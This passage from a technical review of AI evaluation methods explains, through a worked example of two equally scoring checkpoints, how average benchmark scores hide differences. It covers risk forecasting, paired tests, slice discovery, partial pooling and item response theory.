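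They also compared their method with one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, so that ordinary queries determine the forecast. In one test, both methods forecast how often queries would exceed a high probability that none, or almost none, had reached in the small sample. Because the mean and spread of ordinary queries are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones, forecasts from the bell curve were wrong by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000 on average, while those from the ten riskiest queries were wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7.

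The average error of the better method also hides how large some of its errors were. Across forecasts of the highest probability, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high because it makes a model look safer than it is.

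Looking only at the worst query can understate the danger in another way. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though no single query is risky. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the combined risk,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n),

where the p's are the elicitation probabilities.

These forecasts require the test queries to come from the same source as the queries in use. People who want dangerous information will change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users will find applications that no test covered. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while a popular model receives billions. The method estimates how often known kinds of query will cause a failure, but it cannot predict failures from kinds missing from the test.

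### Publishing the result for each question

In 2023, Burnell and fifteen co-authors called for researchers to publish results for each test question, known as instance-level results, and to break down scores by features likely to affect performance. An analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Outsiders can sometimes recover the missing details by repeating an evaluation, but this is expensive, and companies may restrict access to their models. The group praised HELM, a benchmark for language models, for releasing its full results.

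Researchers have since built better ways to share this information. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results and a community repository to hold them. Berriche and colleagues have published their audit results there, and their software records each question's score and the model's original output. Salaudeen and colleagues released the subsets they found, so other researchers can test new models on them. But Amini and colleagues did not release scores for individual examples, even though their conversations come from public collections. These cases don't show how common full reporting is today, and the 4% figure is at least three years old.

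Some results have to stay private, for instance because they concern identifiable patients. Publishing test questions can also spoil a benchmark, since later models may be trained on them. Developers could reduce this risk by releasing a code number and a score for each question instead of its text. Other researchers could then find the questions on which two models' scores differ, although they would need the text to work out why.

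## Methods for checking what a single number conceals

Anyone who has a model's result on each question can check what the average hides, usually with simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints from the same training run, A and the later B, on the same 1,000 questions, 800 on common topics and 200 on rare ones.

| | Common questions | Rare questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
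| A | 640 of 800 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |
| B | 680 of 800 (85%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

The overall score gives the developer no reason to prefer either checkpoint.

### Plotting the distribution

The chance of success on each question is more informative than a histogram of right and wrong answers, which is the same for both checkpoints, with one bar of 720 and another of 280. The developer can estimate that chance by asking the question many times or, if the answer is a single token, by recording the probability the model gives the correct token. Suppose the questions fall into three groups.

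| Chance of a right answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 170 questions | 250 questions |
| About half | 220 questions | 60 questions |
| Almost certain | 610 questions | 690 questions |

Both checkpoints still average 720 right answers (220/2 + 610 for A and 60/2 + 690 for B). But compared with A, B has 80 more questions that it almost always gets right and 80 more that it almost always gets wrong.

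Mean loss also separates the two checkpoints. If the chances in the three groups are 1%, 50% and 99%, both checkpoints still have an accuracy of about 72%, but A's mean loss is 0.94 and B's is 1.20, because the logarithm heavily penalises B's extra failures.

The same histogram shows how much repeated attempts would improve the measurement. The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance behind it into two parts. If p is the chance of success on a question, then

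variance of a single score = variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p).

For A, this is 0.202 = 0.147 + 0.055. Averaging many attempts at each question removes the 0.055 term and lowers A's standard error from 1.4 percentage points to 1.2. B has few questions with uncertain answers, so repeated attempts would barely lower its standard error.

Miller advises against removing this randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are. On a true-or-false test with values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every p into 0 or 1. Repeated answers to the same question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

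### Comparing paired answers

Because both checkpoints answered the same questions, the developer can compare them one question at a time.

| | Common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 610 | 30 | 640 |
| Only A right | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Only B right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The average is unchanged because 80 losses cancel 80 gains. That makes 160 changed answers, but just asking A every question twice would change about 110, half of the 220 questions on which it succeeds about half the time. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number.

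McNemar's test measures whether the changes favour one side. If b questions are right only for A and c only for B, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

When neither checkpoint is better, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The formula leaves out questions on which the checkpoints agree because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference. With 80 changes each way, the test finds no significant difference overall. But it finds a significant difference in B's favour on common questions (39²/100 = 15.2) and in A's favour on rare ones (39²/60 = 25.4). The formula is an approximation that works poorly with few changes, so the software library *evalci* (2026) switches to an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25.

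Pairing also makes the overall comparison more precise. If the developer treated the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of their difference would be 2.0 points. Pairing reduces it to √(0.16/1,000), or 1.3 points, and averaging many attempts would bring it just below 1 point. The gain can be larger on a small test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models scoring around 50% on the 164 coding problems of HumanEval must be 11 points apart for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

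A steady gap between two training curves does not by itself show that one run is better, because every point uses the same tasks, and another set might favour the other run. Wang describes two runs tested on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one ahead of the other at every step. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference, and the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the paired difference to 3.5 standard errors.

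Averaging over checkpoints makes abrupt changes harder to see, because it spreads a one-step jump over five steps. Repeating attempts at each checkpoint reduces the noise without this blurring, but takes more compute. For a question with a 50% success rate, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten attempts and 5 with a hundred.

### Splitting by known slices

A slice is a subset of the test questions that share a property, such as a rare topic. A score on a slice needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for the limited number of questions. The intervals below for A and B use Wilson's formula, which keeps them between 0% and 100%. The last column uses the paired answers.

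| | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 77.1% to 82.6% | 82.4% to 87.3% | +2.6 to +7.4 points |
| Rare | 33.5% to 46.9% | 15.0% to 26.1% | −27.1 to −12.9 points |

The paired interval for the difference on common questions excludes zero, even though the checkpoints' separate intervals overlap slightly. A reader who looked only at the separate intervals might wrongly conclude that the checkpoints could be equally good there. Estimates from small slices are much less certain. If there were only 20 rare questions, A's 40% would have a margin of about 21 points either way.

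Related questions also give less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 200 rare questions came from 40 passages, with five questions on each, and all five always had the same result, they would give only as much information as 40 independent questions. The standard error of the 20-point gap would then rise from 3.6 points to 8.1. Real tests fall between this extreme and full independence. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34, but raised it by only about a tenth on another, RACE-H.

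### Searching for unknown slices

If nobody had labelled the rare questions, the developer would need slice discovery, an automatic search for groups on which a model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a well-known method for images and medical recordings. It has three steps:

1. Convert each input into a list of numbers, using a network trained to give matching images and descriptions similar numbers.
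2. Fit a statistical model that groups inputs with similar numbers, true labels and predictions. A setting controls how much weight errors receive relative to resemblance.
3. Find the phrase whose numbers best match what distinguishes the group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they already knew of a slice of the data where the model performed poorly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For slices where a model relied on a misleading association, simply sorting examples by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's grouping step. The team warns that such tools can give a false sense of security, since a model may be failing on slices the search missed.

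An imperfect match also weakens the evidence. If a search returned 100 questions of which 80 were rare, A's expected score on all 100 would be 48% and B's would be 33%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 15.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups the questions used to test language models by the skills they require. A language model describes the skill behind each question, and a clustering algorithm arranges the questions in a tree, from broad skills to narrow ones. The method then tests whether accuracy at each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. A branch containing the rare questions would count as a weakness of both A and B if the threshold were 50%, but only of B if it were 30%.

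On the mathematics benchmark MATH, EvalTree found that GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that uses trigonometry. Breaking down results this way can also expose faults in the scoring. In Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, much weaker models ranked above GPT-4 on one group of requests. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

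*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) presents a method for finding differences between two models, rather than the failures of one. It combines a numerical description of each word in its context with the probabilities that the two models give that word, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find recurring features. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost equal perplexities per word (9.86 and 9.80), yet comparisons between these two families produced more distinguishing features than comparisons between models whose perplexities differed much more. For example, Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo was better at predicting commas and semicolons.

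People still have to judge whether a group of examples, or slice, makes sense, and labelling is slow. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced the labelling needed by asking a person mainly about the examples the algorithm was least sure of. On several slices of toxic comments, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels.

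### Guarding against false patterns

Testing many slices will produce some apparent differences by chance. If a developer tested 100 slices at the usual 5% significance level and none truly differed, about five would still look significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 slices, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) is below 0.0005. The rare slice passes, with a p-value of about 0.0000005, and so does the common slice, at about 0.0001. But the correction makes small slices even harder to assess. If there are only 20 rare questions, and five are answered correctly only by A and one only by B, the exact p-value is 0.22,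 which is above even the uncorrected 5% threshold.

Correcting for multiple tests can change published conclusions. To check whether their features also appeared in text that the models wrote, Tjuatja and Neubig tested eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and found six significant differences at the 5% level. Only three would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. Comparing many models raises the same problem, since six models form 15 pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 exam questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both paired comparisons and a correction for multiple tests.

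When an algorithm uses the errors to choose its slices, the number of tests is hard to count. Held-out confirmation avoids this problem. The developer sets aside half of the questions, searches the other half, writes down a rule for the most interesting slice, and tests that rule once on the held-out half. If the held-out half contains 100 rare questions, of which 25 are answered correctly only by A and 5 only by B, McNemar's statistic is 19²/30 = 12.0. This is strong evidence without a correction for multiple tests, because the developer ran only one.

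Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for both the search and the confirmation. Testing on held-out models does not replace testing on held-out questions, as OODSelect's results on fixed images showed. Zeng and colleagues did not correct for the many branches they tested, but they did check the weak branches on new questions, where accuracy generally stayed below the chosen threshold.

### Partial pooling

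When a developer needs an estimate for every small slice, partial pooling combines each slice's own score with the average of the wider group. Suppose the 200 rare questions cover ten topics with 20 questions each, and B gets only one question right on one topic, or 5%. Its average over all rare questions is 20%. In a simple version of the method, the estimate is

w × (slice score) + (1 − w) × (group average),  where w = s² / (s² + v).

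Here s² is the variance of the true success rates across topics, and v is the variance caused by having few questions. At a success rate of 20%, v = 0.2 × 0.8/20 = 0.008. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, s² is 0.01 and w is 0.56, so the estimate for the topic is 11.7%. With 200 questions instead of 20, w would be 0.93 and the estimate 6.1%.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) describes the trade-off by splitting the expected squared error of an estimate into variance and squared bias. In this example, the raw topic scores have a typical error of 8.9 points, all from variance. Using the group average for every topic gives a typical error of 10 points, almost all from bias. Partial pooling lowers the typical error to 6.7 points.

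That improvement is an average over topics, so it can hide a bad result for one of them. If B's true success rate on the unusual topic is 5%, the pooled estimate is more than twice as high. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), too much pooling biases estimates and too little makes them unstable. Someone looking for dangerous exceptions should therefore report the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

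### Reweighting to the intended use

The test contains 20% rare questions, but the people who use the model may ask more or fewer. If rare questions make up a share r of use, the expected scores are

A: 80(1 − r) + 40r = 80 − 40r

B: 85(1 − r) + 20r = 85 − 65r.

These are equal only when r = 0.2, so the tie depends on the test's mix of questions. If half of the questions asked in practice were rare, A would score 60% and B 52.5%.

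Reweighting makes the comparison less precise, because each rare question now counts four times as much as each common one. The standard error of the difference rises from 1.3 points to 1.9, and A's lead of 7.5 points has a confidence interval from 3.8 to 11.2. The calculation also assumes that users' rare questions resemble the rare questions in the test.

A split that helps in choosing a checkpoint may not explain why B got worse. Suppose 160 of the 200 rare questions are long. A gets 64 of these right and B gets 24, while both get 16 of the 40 short ones right. B's problem may then be question length, and more training on rare topics might not fix it. But if rare questions in deployment are also mostly long, the split by rarity still gives the right forecast.

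The property used to split the test must also not depend on the checkpoint's behaviour. If the developer grouped questions by the length of each checkpoint's answer, A's "short answers" group could contain easy questions and B's could contain hard ones. The developer would then be comparing the two checkpoints' accuracy on different questions.

### Pointwise profiles

With many models, a researcher can ask how success on one input changes as overall accuracy rises. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, call this relation the input's accuracy profile. They train a family of classifiers with increasing resources, such as training time, and plot

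horizontal axis: accuracy over the whole test

vertical axis: the chance that a model with that accuracy gets this input right.

Profiles, which show how the chance of success on a single input changes with a model's overall accuracy, fall into four types. Even weak models classify easy inputs correctly, and even the best models misclassify hard ones. On compatible inputs, the chance of success closely follows overall accuracy. On non-monotone inputs, it falls over some range as overall accuracy rises. Weaker classifiers mistook one photograph of corn cobs for honeycomb, while somewhat better ones could rule out honeycomb but not yet confidently identify corn.

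The profiles always average to the diagonal line, because the mean chance of success among models with 70% accuracy must be 70%. Any falling profiles must therefore be offset by others that rise faster than the average.

Kaplun and colleagues collected 1,000 images with falling profiles into a test called CIFAR-10-Neg. To filter out mislabelled images, they first removed any that a separate, stronger model got wrong. As accuracy on the ordinary test rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 points. The same happened with an architecture that they had not used to select the images. Models pretrained on other images showed no such decline.

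Profiles take a lot of compute because each point requires several models, and using too few can create false declines. The researchers' non-monotonicity score is the sum of every fall in a profile, and they count a total above 10 points as noticeable, so three chance dips of 4 points each would be enough. A smooth profile can also hide changes that are staggered across training runs, because it averages over those runs.

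A profile cannot separate checkpoints A and B, because both have 72% accuracy and are therefore plotted at the same position on the horizontal axis. Averaging them there would give a 30% success rate on rare questions, which neither checkpoint has.

Wang later took a similar approach to language models, arranging models and questions in a grid by accuracy, and found that models with similar overall scores tended to succeed on the same questions. OODSelect extended the search for declining inputs by selecting whole subsets at once.

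### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that model m answers question i correctly is

σ(θ_m − b_i),  where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function.

Here θ_m is the model's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. The two-parameter version uses σ(a_i(θ_m − b_i)), where a_i controls how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of answering correctly by guessing.

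A developer can use this method to tell that a model with a low score took a harder test, but it can still hide the same differences that an average hides. When models answer the same questions, the Rasch model's estimate of ability depends only on the total score, so A and B get the same estimate. A fit to these two checkpoints would predict 82.5% on common questions and 30% on rare ones for both. The developer would discover the difference between them only by comparing those predictions with the real results.

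*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that even in the two-parameter version, a model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every question. This version therefore cannot represent a case in which model A is better on rare questions and model B on common ones, nor can it represent non-monotone profiles. The paper instead gives each model and question a position in a shared space and lets the distance between them affect the chance of success. A model can then do unusually well on questions near its own position.

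Such statistical models need many test-takers, but benchmarks often have far more questions than language models to answer them. With only A and B, the Rasch model would have to estimate the difficulty of each of 1,000 questions from just two answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the probabilities that language models give to the answer options, with the aim of getting more information from each answer.

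Researchers have nevertheless used item response theory with language models in several ways. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits all three versions to 53 sets of results from multilingual mathematics and knowledge tests. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies the theory to models that mark students' answers. It also cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who used the theory to help decide which model should handle a query, and Choi and colleagues (2026), who used it to examine how reliable models are as judges.

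### Matching the check to the problem

The table matches each of the five ways a number can mislead to the checks most likely to detect it.

| Problem | Check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered changes | Plot a separate training curve for each question or slice and each random seed; split the loss by direction, as POLCA does, if one prediction depends on several skills | Single curves fluctuate, and the choice of directions affects the result |
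| Cancellation | Count the answers gained and lost, overall and within slices | Answers also change when the same model tries again |
| Unequal weighting | Report the score and size of each slice, then reweight to the intended use | Small slices are noisy, and the future mix may be unknown |
| Same score, different mechanisms | Test unusual inputs and several seeds; ablate components or follow a progress measure | Tests of internals need a hypothesis about the mechanism |
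| Distortion by the metric's formula | Plot the probabilities for each question and calculate a second metric | The second metric can introduce its own distortion |

The question-level checks can't explain what changed inside B. A shift in the local learning coefficient could suggest which checkpoints to examine. Patching activations from A into B could then show which components matter for the rare questions. Patching is more likely to work between checkpoints from one run than between networks with different seeds, whose components may not correspond.

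### When the mean is the right number

If the developer wants to minimise total cost and knows how people will use the model, a mean is the correct quantity. The expected cost per question is the sum over slices of

(share of use) × (error rate) × (cost of an error).

If the mix of questions in use matches the test and every error costs £2 to correct, A and B each cost £560 per 1,000 questions. The developer can reasonably be indifferent between them, even though they fail on different questions. If an error on a rare question costs £10 and other errors still cost £2, A costs 160 × £2 + 120 × £10 = £1,520, and B costs 120 × £2 + 160 × £10 = £1,840. Mean cost is still the right basis for the decision, but equal accuracy no longer implies equal mean cost.

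This reasoning assumes that the harms from different errors can be added together. It does not apply if the developer has promised every group of users a minimum standard, or if a single failure could be disastrous. The mean can also mislead if the developer can use both checkpoints. Sending common questions to B and rare ones to A would give 680 + 80 = 760 right answers, or 76%, if the developer can tell the two kinds apart in advance.
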